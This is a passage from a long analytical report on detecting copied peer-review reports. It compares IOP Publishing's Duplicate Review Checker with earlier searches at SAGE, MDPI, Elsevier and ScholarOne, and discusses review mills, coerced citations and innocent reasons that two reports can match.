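To train a model like this, a publisher would need pairs of reports that investigators have already judged to be misconduct or innocent. Day suggested taking these from past investigations. But investigators mostly see pairs that some earlier method flagged, so the model would learn little about the copies that method missed. The publisher would need to add pairs that had not been flagged.

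Plain text matching remains useful for the investigation even with a good model, because an editor can put two reports side by side, highlight the identical passages and ask the reviewer to explain them. An embedding score of 0.93 doesn't identify which passages match.

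## Earlier searches for duplicated reports, and whether the checker is the first

IOP Publishing was not the first publisher to search its own archive for copied reports. Day told Retraction Watch that the idea at SAGE came from an editor who noticed that two reviewers had left identical comments on two different manuscripts. Day looked through a long list of plagiarism checkers, found none suited to the task, and built several simple searches instead. Nobody at SAGE was looking for paper mills at the time, and they were surprised to find one.

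### Six searches at SAGE

Day started with reviewers' comments from 23 SAGE journals, but dropped four journals that gave reviewers a list of questions, because many reviewers pasted the questions into their comments. Day also removed comments shorter than 150 characters, comments on revised manuscripts and comments that recommended rejection. Excluding rejections makes sense when looking for people who want papers accepted, but it misses any reviewer who reuses the same text to reject papers.

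This left 218,204 comments on 66,815 articles in 19 journals, from 62,794 reviewer accounts. Reviewers can write one comment to the authors and another to the editor, and Day counted the two separately, so one report could count as two comments.

Day then ran six searches for text shared by two or more accounts. A reviewer who sent the same report to ten journals from a single account would not appear in the results.

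| What the search looked for | Preparation | Search time | Accounts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical comments | 16 seconds | under 1 second | 29 |
| Comments with many sentences in common | 14 minutes | under 1 second | 58 or 72 |
| Comments with many shingles in common (MinHash) | 24 minutes | 23 minutes | 98 |
| Similar comments (Elasticsearch) | 18 minutes | 9 hours 19 minutes | 204 |
| Sentences with the same mistakes | chosen by hand | under 1 second | 58 |
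| Sentences similar to those of accounts already found | 3 hours 30 minutes | 21 minutes | 297 |

The number of accounts found by the search for shared sentences is uncertain because Day's figures are inconsistent. The list of search times gives 58. But Day also counted the accounts that one search found and another missed, and those counts add up only if the sentence search found 72. The 58 may be a copying mistake, since it is also the result for shared mistakes.

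To find identical comments, Day first removed punctuation and numbers and dropped anything under 20 words, because many reviewers use exactly the same words to thank the editor for the opportunity to review. The search took almost no time, but it found only 29 of the 357 accounts that Day eventually listed.

The Elasticsearch comparison was the slowest, taking nine hours, though that is only about 0.15 seconds per comment. It also produced a lot of what Day calls noise, meaning pairs of accounts that belonged to no larger group.

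The last search in the table found the most accounts partly because Day started with the accounts from the other searches and looked for anyone else who had written similar sentences. This method can find someone who copies two sentences of a template and writes the rest afresh, but such a match is weaker evidence.

Day had planned to try a few methods and keep the best one, but each found accounts that others missed. Even the search for identical comments found four accounts that MinHash did not, because only the identical-comment search ignored punctuation and numbers. Together, the two Elasticsearch searches found 329 of the 357 accounts.

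### From matching comments to a network of accounts

A list of 357 accounts is too long to investigate all at once, and most of the matches were probably harmless. Day therefore drew the results as a network, with a point for each account and a line between any two accounts that had shared text. Most accounts formed pairs or very small groups, but there was one large cluster. Two reviewers might write the same short comment by chance, but dozens of accounts are very unlikely to use the same comments repeatedly unless someone is supplying them.

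To decide which accounts to investigate first, Day ranked them with PageRank, a formula that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. An account scores highly if it has links to many others, especially to accounts with few other links:

PR(a) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(b)/L(b)

Here N is the number of accounts in the network, the sum covers every account b that shares text with account a, and L(b) is the number of links that b has. The constant d is usually 0.85. If an investigator kept following links from account to account and occasionally jumped to a random one, an account's PageRank would be the share of time the investigator spent there.

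The scores add up to 1, so the average in a network of 357 accounts is about 0.003. Day's two highest-ranking accounts scored 0.052 and 0.050, and the next scored 0.027. Accounts like these are good places to start because each leads to many others.

The ranking can miss large groups of linked accounts. PageRank picks out accounts with more links than their neighbours, so 47 accounts that were all linked to one another would each get exactly the average score, just as two accounts linked only to each other do. An investigator therefore also needs to look at the picture of the network.

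### What Day found

After Day removed 29 accounts with an innocent explanation, 357 accounts that had produced full or partial duplicates remained, or 0.57% of all accounts. *Searching for Misconduct and Paper Mills in Peer Review Comments*, Day's summary for the 2022 Peer Review Congress, gives the share as 0.05%, but that must be a misprint, since 357 out of about 63,000 is more than ten times as much.

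These accounts had reviewed 972 articles, or 1.5% of the total. Day counted every article reviewed by an account that had shared text with another, even if its report on that article was original, so fewer than 972 may have received a copied report.

The large cluster contained 47 accounts, which had reviewed 77 articles in total. Day assumed that a paper mill controlled all 47. The evidence was the repeated comments and a spot check of the journals' records, which showed that editors had rejected some of the manuscripts because they suspected a paper mill. This is good evidence that a mill was behind the cluster, but not that every account in it was fake. The search for similar sentences had added accounts to the cluster, and some of these might belong to real reviewers who had borrowed a phrase.

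Reports from the cluster rose sharply in early 2018 and then slowly declined. There were fewer than two articles per account, so most of these reviewers would have looked unremarkable to any single editor. The network included far more authors than reviewers. Where an author had recommended one of the 47 accounts, Day thought a paper mill had probably produced the manuscript too, so one copied report can expose several fake papers.

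In the interview with Retraction Watch, Day estimated that fewer than one in a thousand of the comments were suspicious, which would be at most about 200. Day also said that SAGE had much more effective ways to find paper mills, so copied reports were a useful extra clue.

### Searches of published reports

Other researchers have searched published reports for duplicates. Hubert and colleagues presented their search at the World Conference on Research Integrity in June 2024. They found 74,179 pairs of reports that were at least 75% similar among the reports on 135,437 MDPI articles from 2011 to 2022.

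The pairs involved only about 5,100 reports, or 1.6%. A single group of 300 identical reports makes 44,850 pairs. Some of the matches were also very short, and reports of fewer than 20 words made up 2.7% of the collection.

The data had other faults. The program that collected the reports from MDPI's website sometimes saved only part of a report, such as the word "Summary:", and sometimes the same report appeared twice for one paper. Hubert and colleagues concluded that they had found questionable practices, but few compared with the number of reports they had processed.

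For the 2025 Peer Review Congress, the same three researchers and Wendeline Swart tried a more varied collection. Labbé, Hubert and colleagues, in *Evidence of Use of Template-Based Peer Review Reports*, examined 148,159 first-round reports in four datasets:

- 122,831 reports from 11 MDPI journals
- 12,959 reports from seven PeerJ journals
- 12,061 reports from five conferences on language processing and the publishing platform F1000Research
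- 308 reports from the BMJ

Labbé and colleagues removed common words such as "the" and counted two reports as highly similar if their cosine similarity was above 0.75. Depending on the dataset, between 0.5% and 1.3% of reports were highly similar to another, and 0.8% to 3% of articles had at least one such report. They do not give the rate for each dataset, and one end of a range could come from very few matching reports. In the BMJ dataset, a single matching pair would make up 0.65% of the reports.

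Shorter overlaps were about ten times as common. Between 8% and 12% of reports shared a sequence of at least ten terms with another report, again excluding common words. Including those words raised the range to 11% to 25%. Ten shared words may be only a polite opening sentence, so Labbé and colleagues read the reports that shared more than 100 words. They found that reviewers had reused very generic passages from report to report, and that different named reviewers had sometimes used the same passage. This shows that reviewers use templates and that some templates circulate, but not how many of those reviewers belong to a mill.

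### Why the rates are hard to compare

IOP Publishing's rate of 0.5% looks very close to some of these results:

| Search | What it counted | What counted as a match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOP Publishing | reports | at least 60% overlap | 0.5% |
| Day | reviewer accounts | text shared with another account | 0.57% |
| Hubert and colleagues | reports | at least 75% similarity | 1.6% |
| Labbé and colleagues | reports | cosine similarity above 0.75 | 0.5–1.3% |

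The close agreement between IOP Publishing's result and Day's is a coincidence. Day counted accounts rather than reports, so an account with one copied comment counted as much as one with fifty. Day also left out anyone who reused their own reports under one account, whereas IOP Publishing's matches include reports that went to several manuscripts as well as reports under different names. Counting reports and including this kind of reuse could have given Day a quite different result.

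The formulas for measuring similarity also differ, and IOP Publishing's is unknown. Labbé and colleagues would have called the two sample reports in the previous section highly similar, but they score only 50% on the sentence measure that Day used.

The same habits will also produce a higher rate of matches in a larger archive, because a report has far more chances to match another among half a million than among 308. The type of report matters too. Journals mostly publish reports only on articles they accept, and Day removed recommendations to reject, while IOP Publishing searched its own confidential archive. IOP Publishing's reviewers are also mainly physicists. Labbé and colleagues suggest that scientific fields and the habits of journals and publishers could explain some of the differences between their datasets.

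Heavy overlap was rare in all four searches, affecting less than 2% of whatever each one counted. Publishers would have to run the same program with the same threshold to find out whether one has a bigger problem than another. They could do this by exchanging only their totals, without sharing any reports.

### Who says that the checker is the first

The claim that the checker is the first of its kind comes from Indian Printer and Publisher, which introduced its article as "First duplicate peer review detection tool to weed out reviewer fraud". The rest of the article repeats the company's text almost word for word. Holst wrote only that such patterns had been difficult to identify "until now". An editor at the magazine may have added the "first", or it may come from a version of the announcement that the company sent to journalists.

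Day's work alone doesn't refute the claim, because it was a one-off study of old comments rather than a tool that editors use every day. In 2022 Day spoke of the "potential" to create a screening tool, which suggests that SAGE did not yet have one. However, other companies also had tools in daily use.

### The fraud alert in ScholarOne

ScholarOne, the submission system that IOP Publishing uses, has had an automatic fraud alert since 2017. According to Silverchair, which now owns the system, a professor was caught reviewing his own paper, and the engineer Greg Mowery told a colleague, Chris Heid, that the software could catch such cases. Heid dared him to try, and Mowery built the alert in 2015.

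Clarivate, the owner at the time, offered the alert to journals for free. Heid said in Retraction Watch's *Can you spot a fake?* (2017) that the alert combined more than 30 factors, including web traffic and profile information. During testing, one alert led a journal to reject a paper it had accepted but not yet published. When asked about false positives and missed cases, Heid gave no figures and compared the alerts to a bank's warnings about unusual card payments.

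Silverchair's *Unusual Activity Detection User Guide* (2025) lists what can trigger an alert. A very fast review counts as a minor sign. A free email address or a reviewer suggested by the author is more serious, and the most serious sign is several accounts submitting papers or reviews from the same computer. Nothing on the list involves the text of the report. A reviewer who uses their own computer and a university email address, and waits a while before submitting, could probably paste in an old report without triggering an alert.

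Silverchair says the system flagged 939,331 manuscripts in 2024, a figure that includes those rated as low risk. It also credits the system with stopping the publication of 68,825 high-risk manuscripts. Journals reject many papers, so they would have turned down some of these without an alert. The tool came before IOP Publishing's and also looks for reviewer fraud, but it does not detect duplicate reports.

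### Elsevier's search for duplicate comments

Elsevier provides the best evidence against the magazine's wording. *Large-scale flagging of Research Integrity Misconduct at Elsevier* (Kashnitsky, Chamezopoulos and Anning, 2024) describes how the publisher began large paper mill investigations in autumn 2022 and flagged about 500 papers for staff to examine, using duplicate reviewer comments as one of five signals. Kashnitsky had already recommended the MinHash method to Day for the SAGE study.

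One reviewer account in the investigation had written 71 reviews for a single journal, 47 of them within two days. More than 200 pairs of its comments were identical or nearly so. Only 21 identical reviews would produce that many pairs, but that is still a lot for one journal to receive without noticing.

Elsevier later built this check into its Editorial Process Integrity Checker, or EPIC, a program that can process up to about a million papers at a time and reports around 20 signs of possible misconduct. For duplicate comments, it shows the repeated passage, the number of reports that contain it and the accounts that submitted them. An investigator can therefore judge a match without searching for the original. IOP Publishing has not said whether its alerts show editors this much detail.

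Kashnitsky and colleagues presented EPIC as a prototype at the same 2024 conference as the MDPI search. By then, EPIC and Elsevier's citation tools had helped with more than 90 large cases. In one case, investigators used duplicate and generic reviews to examine a batch of special issues before and after publication. So two years before IOP Publishing's announcement, Elsevier had a working tool that found duplicate reports, and sometimes used it early enough to stop a paper.

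Unlike the Duplicate Review Checker, EPIC ran when investigators gave it a batch of papers to examine, usually because they already had concerns. Elsevier was also developing a program to monitor many journals continuously and send alerts, but in 2024 the signals it had working covered authors, citations and references, not reviewers' comments.

### Tools at other publishers

Most other publishers' tools check for things other than duplicated reports. Frontiers has software that looks for conflicts of interest between authors and prospective reviewers, such as shared grants or earlier papers together, according to *We're all using it*. *AI Tools to Support Innovating Peer Review* describes MDPI's Reviewer Finder, which analyses a submission's topic to help find suitable reviewers. Springer Nature's in-house tools check manuscripts for AI-generated text, problematic images and irrelevant references.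 Wiley's paper mill detection service also concentrates on manuscripts and their authors.

The American Association for Cancer Research ran a detector for AI-generated text on 29,544 review comments from 2021 to 2024, according to Nature's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews*. The association intended to start screening all incoming comments this way, according to Briefly's digest of the same article. That would be routine screening of reports, possibly before IOP Publishing announced its own, but for AI-generated text rather than copied text.

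On 22 October 2026, Silverchair announced that journals using ScholarOne could add checks from the company ReviewerZero. Hansen (2026) writes in *ReviewerZero Joins the Silverchair Universe* that these cover reviewers when a journal invites them and their reports when they arrive. The announcement came more than five months after IOP Publishing's, so it doesn't affect whether IOP Publishing's checker was the first, but it could bring checks on reports to publishers that don't want to build their own.

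### What remains of the claim

Software had found duplicate reports before the Duplicate Review Checker, and automatic defences against fake reviewers also existed. But IOP Publishing seems to be the first publisher to automatically compare the text of every incoming report with a large archive, without waiting for someone to become suspicious. Eggleton confirmed in July 2026 that the check was automatic for all new submissions. Piniewski and colleagues, who studied review mills, knew of no routine screening of reports in 2024, the year of IOP Publishing's pilot.

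Even so, it is safer to call IOP Publishing the first publisher known to have announced such a system than the first to have one. Publishers have good reasons to keep quiet about how they catch fraud. Elsevier already had nearly everything it needed to check every new report, and could have started at any time after 2024 without telling anyone.

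## Review mills, plagiarised reports and reused templates

When two reports share most of their text, software gives them the same overlap score whether one person wrote both or two strangers did. To explain the overlap, an investigator has to find out who first wrote the text and how it got into the second report.

The most innocent explanation is that a reviewer reused their own text. Some reviewers keep a file of standard remarks, or open their last report and change the title. In *Emerging plagiarism in peer-review evaluation reports*, Piniewski, Jarić and colleagues call this self-plagiarism but consider it tolerable in some cases, such as when a well-organised reviewer collects stock phrases for problematic papers.

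A reviewer can also plagiarise a stranger's report. This requires access to other people's reports, so it became much easier when journals began to publish them.

The reviewers in a review mill share boilerplate and submit it under several names, usually to gain citations for members of the group.

These practices are hard to tell apart by the names on the reports, because most reviewers are anonymous and one person with two reviewer accounts looks like two people. Someone outside a mill may also copy a report that the mill has written. Citation requests are often the best clue, because someone who copies a stranger's report has little reason to ask for citations to the stranger's work.

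### Copying from published reports

Mikołaj Piniewski, a hydrologist at the Warsaw University of Life Sciences, came across copied reports among the reviews of two manuscripts he had co-authored. The manuscripts had received seven reports in total, some of them vague and full of odd jargon and language errors. An online plagiarism checker gave five of the seven a similarity of between 44% and 100% with text on the internet. Editors usually look more closely at a manuscript when its similarity exceeds 10–15%.

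Piniewski and colleagues took one of the five, which had scored 59%, split it into pieces of one to three sentences and searched Google for each piece. They found exact matches in 22 published reports from 2021 to 2023, on manuscripts from many disciplines. The matching pieces were 21 to 44 words long, which makes coincidence almost impossible. Many of the copied reports combined sentences from several older reports.

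For a second search, they chose a 43-word passage because it contained so many mistakes. It includes the complaint that "the debate or Argument is not clear stated in the introduction session". Using Google, they found versions of the passage in 50 reports on articles in 19 journals. Half of the reports contained it word for word, and the others had small changes, such as one different word or a missing sentence.

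MDPI had published 29 of the articles, PLOS 14 and Elsevier three. MDPI and PLOS publish many of their reports and most other publishers don't, so these counts don't show that MDPI has the most copying. Five of the 50 reports came from journals that keep reports confidential, and the articles' authors had apparently put those reports online themselves. Copying therefore also happens at journals where outsiders normally can't look for it.

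Two of the 50 manuscripts dated from 2019 and 22 from 2022. The passage was probably spreading, but part of the increase may be because more reports were being published, which gave Google more to find.

One person reusing their own text can't explain all the reports that contain this badly written passage. Thirteen of the reports were signed, and 11 of those came from different people. Piniewski and colleagues call the practice plagiarism, although they admit that most reviewers' anonymity makes it hard to distinguish from self-plagiarism. The passage could also be a template that circulates among colleagues. But it does not ask for any citations, and nothing in the study connects the people who signed, so plagiarism is a better explanation than a review mill.

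Besides the discounts and reviewing records that any reviewer can earn, Piniewski and colleagues suggest several reasons for copying a report instead of declining the invitation. Members of an editorial board may have to deliver a certain number of reports and find it awkward to refuse the editor-in-chief. In Poland, researchers list their reviews in the periodic assessment of their work. Some reviewers may not trust their own English, which would also explain why so many people copied an error-filled passage without correcting it. Piniewski and colleagues also consider it possible that editors at some predatory journals paste together reports themselves to hide that nobody has reviewed the paper.

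Publishing review reports makes copying easier to discover but also supplies more text to copy. Piniewski and colleagues still favour publication, and their search would have been impossible without it.

### Groups that share boilerplate

María de los Ángeles Oviedo-García, a marketing professor in Seville, uncovered the best-known review mill after reading a reviewer's report in MDPI's Journal of Clinical Medicine. The reviewer had told the authors that they "should cite recently published articles such as" two papers that the reviewer had co-written. Oviedo-García searched for similar sentences and eventually found 85 very similar reports in 23 MDPI journals, on articles published between August 2022 and October 2023, according to Chemistry World.

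Science Surf's *Review mills* quotes Oviedo-García's original post, which shows that the journals ranged from Agronomy and Metals to Nutrients and Water. The reviewers had pasted in one of two standard texts regardless of the subject. In *Trouble at t' (review) mill*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, writing as deevybee (2025), quotes typical remarks, including two that a reviewer could write without opening the manuscript. One is "The title of the manuscript is not impressive so rewrite the title", and the other complains that there are too many keywords.

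So far, the evidence resembles Piniewski's. When someone on X asked whether the reviewers were real people, Oviedo-García looked them up in Scopus, a database of research publications, and found that all ten had worked together. Every paper they asked authors to cite also had at least one of the mill's reviewers as an author. Strangers copying from one another would not have had these connections, so a group is much more likely than a chain of plagiarists, although publication records can't prove that each of the ten wrote the reports under their name.

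Within a few months, Oviedo-García had found three more apparent mills. According to deevybee, Oviedo-García has documented many other examples, nearly all at MDPI, whose published reports are also the easiest to search.

A later investigation examined peer reviews in gynaecological oncology, the treatment of cancers such as those of the ovary and cervix. In *Gaming the peer review system*, Oviedo-García, Aquarius and Bishop (2026) started from one report that contained boilerplate and asked for particular papers to be cited, listing their numbers in PubMed, a database of medical literature. They searched Google for the same phrases, coded the text of the reports they found to measure its similarity, and listed the citations that the reviewers requested.

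They identified 195 reports on 170 articles. Of these reports, 186 suggested citing work that a member of the network had co-written, and authors complied at least partly in 142 articles. Only nine reports made no such request, so at most nine articles received none, and authors complied in between 84% and 88% of the articles that did. Because there were 25 more reports than articles, at least one article received two or more reports from the network. If such an article had only two reviewers, the editor received no advice from outside the network.

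Oviedo-García and colleagues also examined 59 reports on the same articles by other reviewers, to test whether medical reviewers write formulaic reports anyway and whether the articles really lacked important references. Boilerplate and citation recommendations were rare in these reports. The rarity of boilerplate is partly a result of the method, since the first set of reports was found by searching for it. The rarity of citation recommendations is better evidence, because the other reviewers should also have noticed if essential references were missing.

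Retraction Watch's *Review mill in Italy targeting ob-gyn journals, researchers allege* reports that the articles appeared between February 2019 and July 2025, and that the investigators believe well-established Italian physicians run the network. Doctors may rely on these articles when they treat patients, but a reviewer who submits a generic report on a clinical study has not checked it for dangerous mistakes.

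### Searching whole archives

Google finds only what it has indexed, so Reese Richardson, who investigates problems with published research, tried a more systematic method. Richardson started with a weak study of bladder cancer in the journal BMC Cancer, wanted to know how it had passed peer review, and found an anonymous report of about 300 words that barely discussed the study. The reviewer praised the figures, asked how the field would develop over the next five years, and requested five recent papers "only for a matter of consistency".

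Similar phrases turned up in dozens of other reports. In nearly all of them, the reviewer asked for citations to barely relevant papers, almost all of which had the same oncologist among their authors. Richardson explains in *The world's laziest peer reviewer* that the oncologist had signed some of the reports, so this first looked like one person combining self-plagiarism with coerced citation. Richardson then noticed that a frequent co-author of the oncologist had signed other reports with the same phrases and requests. The co-author was therefore either cooperating with the oncologist or letting the oncologist use their name.

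Richardson downloaded the complete published review files of six BMC journals, more than 250,000 documents on almost 38,000 articles, and searched them for the telltale phrases and the PubMed numbers of the oncologist's papers. Forty-five articles had a report from the apparent mill. That is about one in 840, but the rate can't be applied to other journals because Richardson chose these six for having several articles that cited the oncologist. With those from Oviedo-García's manual searches, the total was 104 articles, published from 2021 onwards by at least seven publishers, including Springer Nature, MDPI, PLOS and the BMJ Group.

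No single publisher could have seen this whole pattern in its own archive. But each would have had more information about its own share than Richardson did, because a publisher also has the reports on rejected manuscripts and knows which account submitted each report.

### When an editor belongs to the network

Some members of these networks also had editorial roles, including five people in the gynaecological oncology network. In one case Richardson describes, the oncologist handled a PLOS ONE article as editor, and an anonymous reviewer used the same template and thanked the editor for the invitation.

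In *The Extortionists*, Oviedo-García examined 31 articles that another editor had handled, 29 of them for PLOS ONE. The reviewers asked for citations to 79 papers. The editor had co-written 35 of these, and most of the others were by the editor's frequent co-authors. Oviedo-García suspects that the editor chose reviewers from this circle, but only the journals' records could confirm it. Even if the editor did not choose them to gain citations, an editor who sees reviewers demand citations to the editor's own papers should stop them.

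An alert about duplicate text is of little use if it goes only to an editor like this. IOP Publishing's procedure offers some protection because suspected duplicates also go to its Research Integrity team.

Few replies from the accused are on record. Chemistry World tried to contact three of the reviewers in the first MDPI case, but none responded before the article appeared. MDPI said that it knew of the matter and was investigating. In a comment on *The Extortionists*, a reader objected that the article had confused the co-author of some requested papers with a different researcher of the same name, whom it accused of working with paper mills. The website added a note that several people share the name. Outside investigators have to rely heavily on names, which can lead them to accuse the wrong person.

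### What reviewers gain from citations

In 2019, the journal Bioinformatics banned a reviewer for requesting an average of 35 citations per report. If authors had complied in full, 30 such reports could have brought the reviewer around 950 citations to their own papers. Wren and colleagues noted that the reviewer's website prominently displayed a high h-index and awards for being highly cited. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Reviewers can raise their h-index efficiently by requesting citations to those of their papers that are just short of the number needed to increase it.

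The reviewer could not justify the requests to the journal's satisfaction. Some of the reasons were very weak, such as that the reviewer's papers also analysed sequence data, which is true of much of bioinformatics. Wren and colleagues now consider it substantial when a reviewer requests more than one reference per printed page, so a request for 35 references would be substantial for any paper shorter than 35 pages.

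Wren and colleagues also explain how the reviewer got away with it for so long. Each editor saw only a few of the reports, and one report with too many requests looks like vanity rather than misconduct. An editor who became suspicious could simply stop inviting the reviewer, who then carried on at other journals. Comparing reports across an archive solves part of this problem, but only within one publisher.

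Authors have good reasons to comply, because adding a reference takes a minute and arguing with a reviewer can delay a paper for months or get it rejected. Barnett and Rodgers tested whether reviewers reward citations, using published reports from four journals whose reviewers can approve an article, approve it with reservations or not approve it. They matched the reports to compare mostly reviewers of the same article.

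In the first version of an article, reviewers whose work the authors had cited were no more likely to approve it than other reviewers. In later versions they were. Their chance of approving was 60%, compared with 48% for reviewers whom the authors had not cited. Barnett and Rodgers express this as an odds ratio, which compares the chance of approval divided by the chance of any other verdict in the two groups:

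(0.60 / 0.40) / (0.48 / 0.52) ≈ 1.6

The uncertainty range, 1.16 to 2.23, excludes 1, the value that would mean no difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The timing also suggests that reviewers weren't just favouring articles close to their own work. If they were, the effect should already appear in the first version, before they could ask for anything. However, later versions include more of the articles that reviewers had disagreed about, so the two groups are not quite alike.

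Reviewers who cited their own papers in a report on a later version of an article approved it 14% of the time, compared with 51% for those who did not. Reviewers who cited other people's papers approved it almost as rarely, 17% of the time, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers were withholding approval to get themselves cited. A request for references often just means that the reviewer thinks the article needs more work.

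Reviewers who cited other people's work were more likely than usual to choose the harshest verdict, which was not to approve the article. Those who cited their own work were no more likely than usual to do this, and mostly expressed reservations instead. Barnett and Rodgers suggest that these reviewers may want to give the authors a chance to add the missing citation, which would not happen if the authors abandoned the article.

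A review mill has the same interest in getting papers published. This may be why the reviewer of the bladder cancer study called it suitable for publication while recommending more references and better English. The text around the citation requests only has to look enough like a review for the editor to accept it, and boilerplate is the easiest way to achieve that.

F1000, which publishes the journals in the study, now intervenes when a report contains three or more citations to the reviewer's own articles. Unlike a search for duplicates, a check like this can detect coerced citations even when the rest of the report is original. But members of a mill can avoid it by requesting citations to one another's papers.

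### What counts as a review mill

Researchers and publishers use the term "review mill" in different ways. Oviedo-García introduced it in 2024 for groups of reviewers who produce boilerplate that they can apply to almost any article, mainly to collect citations. *Gaming the peer review system* defines it more loosely, as "individuals" who generate numerous generic reports, typically with suggestions to cite their own work, so one person might qualify. In IOP Publishing's announcement, Holst describes review mills as organisations that produce fake reports, often to inflate citations "for a paying customer".

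The cases in this section fit these definitions to different degrees:

| Case | Signs of cooperation | Generic text | Requests to cite the reviewers or their colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in 50 reports | none found | yes | none in the passage |
| 85 reports at MDPI | all ten reviewers had worked together | yes | in most reports |
| 195 reports in gynaecological oncology | requests for papers by network members | yes | in 186 reports |
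| 104 articles at BMC and elsewhere | co-authors signed reports with the same text | yes | in nearly all reports |
| Reviewer banned by Bioinformatics | none found | unknown | about 35 citations per report |

The three large networks are review mills under both academic definitions. The banned reviewer was not a mill by Oviedo-García's first definition, because there is no sign of a group, and would meet the second only if their reports were also generic. The 50 reports with the faulty passage don't qualify under either definition unless someone finds a connection between the reviewers.

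A harder case is one of the reviewers in *The Extortionists*, who submitted nearly identical reports on 19 manuscripts and asked for citations to 18 of their own articles. This is self-plagiarism used to coerce citations, and by the looser definition it is already a review mill. Two anonymous reports repeated the same text word for word. The same reviewer or an ally may have written them, or someone may have copied a published report, although someone who was only copying is unlikely to have kept the requests to cite this reviewer's papers.

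The term "review mill" is more useful if it refers only to a group. Otherwise it also covers a lone reviewer who reuses text and requests citations to their own work, and finding a review mill gives a publisher no particular reason to look for accomplices. The definition should not require citation requests, because a paper mill may use its reports only to get manuscripts accepted.

Conversely, asking for citations doesn't make a report fraudulent. The University of Milan's *paper mills and review mills* reflects this in its definition, which combines insistent requests for references to the reviewer's work with large-scale production and similar arguments whatever the subject. Labbé and colleagues were more cautious still, and treated the passages shared by named reviewers only as evidence of templates.

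### Whether anyone pays for the reports

Holst's "paying customer" does not match the best-documented cases, where the citations went mostly to the reviewers and their colleagues. But Holst says "often", which allows for mills that nobody pays. IOP Publishing may have seen paid reports in its own investigations, but the announcement gives no example.

The strongest evidence for a commercial trade in reports comes from paper mills. In the SAGE archive, Day found reviewers using the same template as the author of the manuscript they were reviewing, which is hard to explain unless the two were working together or were the same person. Like paper mills, the manuscript agencies that COPE warned about in 2014 sold publications and supplied fake reports as part of the service.

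Statistical evidence also links paper mills to unusually active reviewers. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* used public records from ORCID, a registry that gives researchers a permanent identification number. It found 741 researchers in the earlier stages of their careers who had each recorded more than 250 reviews between 2020 and 2022. About 8% of them belonged to a group whose publication records suggested they had bought or sold authorship, and 51% had written a paper with someone in that group.

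The 741 reviewers claimed about 362,000 reviews, or almost one every two days for each person over three years. Some journals' reviews may appear twice in the records, but this is rare, so double counting can't explain much of the total. It is hard to see how anyone could read that many manuscripts carefully while also doing research. However, the records don't show the text of the reports or any payments. A prolific reviewer may also have written a paper with a dishonest colleague without knowing the colleague was dishonest, and half of these reviewers had no such co-author.

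A customer who paid only for citations would be harder to identify than the networks that Oviedo-García and Richardson found. Those reviewers were identifiable because they requested citations to their own papers. A commercial mill could spread its requests across the papers of many unrelated clients, and no name would stand out until someone compared a large number of its reports.

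## What a match proves, and what follows for reviewers and papers

IOP Publishing's case against copied reports is a short argument:

1. A sound report assesses one particular manuscript.
2. A text that fits two manuscripts does not assess either of them in particular.
3. A duplicate report is therefore unsound.
4. Honest reviewers rarely send duplicates, so a duplicate is a sign of misconduct.

Holst makes the first part of this argument in the announcement, and Eggleton adds the link to misconduct. The argument is a good reason to read the matching reports, but not yet to accuse anyone.

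### Where the argument can fail

A reviewer can fairly send the same report twice if both submissions are the same manuscript. This can happen when one IOP journal rejects a paper, the authors send it unchanged to another, and the second editor invites the same reviewer. The paper still has the same faults, so the old report still applies. Holst defines a duplicate as one report sent for "multiple submissions", which literally includes this case. The checker could exclude such pairs by comparing the manuscripts' titles and authors, but the company has not said whether the checker does this.

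Two manuscripts can also be nearly the same because a paper mill wrote both from one template. COPE's *Systematic manipulation of the publication process* (2021) lists very similar manuscripts by different authors among the signs of organised fraud. An honest reviewer who received two of these could correctly make the same criticisms of both, and the match would then be evidence against the authors.

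A match can pair a good report with a useless one, as when someone copies another reviewer's careful report on solar cells and sends it to a journal about gas sensors. The dates usually show which came first, but not if the original was submitted to another publisher. Its writer could later reuse a paragraph at an IOP journal and look like the copyist.

The biggest gap is between showing that a report is worthless and showing that it is fraudulent. A busy reviewer who pastes in general remarks from an earlier report has let down the editor, but may have no connection with the authors and no stake in whether the paper is published. Under its code of conduct for reviewers, IOP Publishing may disregard a report that shows no "meaningful engagement" with the work, and may treat this as misconduct, with further consequences in serious cases.

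An editor can therefore replace a report after seeing only that it contains no real assessment of the manuscript. Before punishing the reviewer, the publisher needs to know how the text got into the report and who submitted it.

### Innocent reasons for a match

Some repeated text comes from the journal, like the question lists that led Day to drop four SAGE journals. Some reviewers at the other journals had copied subheadings from the instructions, such as "What is the motivation of this paper?", or noted that a paper belonged to a special collection. A program can delete known questions and headings before it compares reports, but someone has to update its list of them whenever a journal changes its form.

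Reviewers also have their own checklists. A physicist who always asks for error bars and access to the data may keep both requests in a file. Copied wording can still reflect a real check if the reviewer has looked at the manuscript. Staff can test this by checking whether the manuscript has the fault. A request for error bars is reasonable if the graphs have none, but if every graph already has them, it is strong evidence that the reviewer did not look. Piniewski and colleagues add that some submission systems may let reviewers choose from stock criticisms compiled by the editor.

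Stock phrases help people who write in a second language avoid mistakes. A reviewer might borrow "The authors should explain more clearly why" and finish the sentence with a point about the experiment. This is harmless unless the reviewer borrows the point too. IOP Publishing also lets reviewers use AI tools to polish a report or translate it into English if they disclose it, and the same tool may give different people's reports similar wording.

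Quotation can also cause a match. Day removed several editors and board members from the SAGE results because they sometimes quoted reviewers' comments or shared templates with one another. Quotations from a report on the same manuscript are easy to recognise, since both texts have the same manuscript number.

Some people also have two accounts. A researcher who changes jobs may register again with a new email address, so the old and new reports will appear to come from different reviewers. Day found cases where the journal had never merged such accounts.

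Co-review can have the same effect. IOP Publishing lets an invited reviewer write a report with a junior colleague, who submits it from their own account. If the senior researcher contributes stock paragraphs and reuses them in a later report, the archive will contain the same text under two names. The company can check this because the senior researcher has to name the colleague when requesting a co-review. Checking would be harder for older reports that students wrote for their supervisors without credit, a practice co-review is meant to replace.

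A few matches are purely clerical. At SAGE, some came from reviewers who had pasted the same comment into the box for authors and the box for editors, and others came from practice documents that staff had created for training.

How common innocent and fraudulent duplication are is hard to tell. Day calls innocent duplication rare in one passage and "significantly more-common than the misconduct cases" in another, though the second passage is about single sentences. The searches found 386 accounts, and Day neither removed 310 of them (80%) as innocent nor attributed them to the paper mill. Day suspected that individuals or small groups had organised some further frauds, but did not count them.

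### Evidence that strengthens a case

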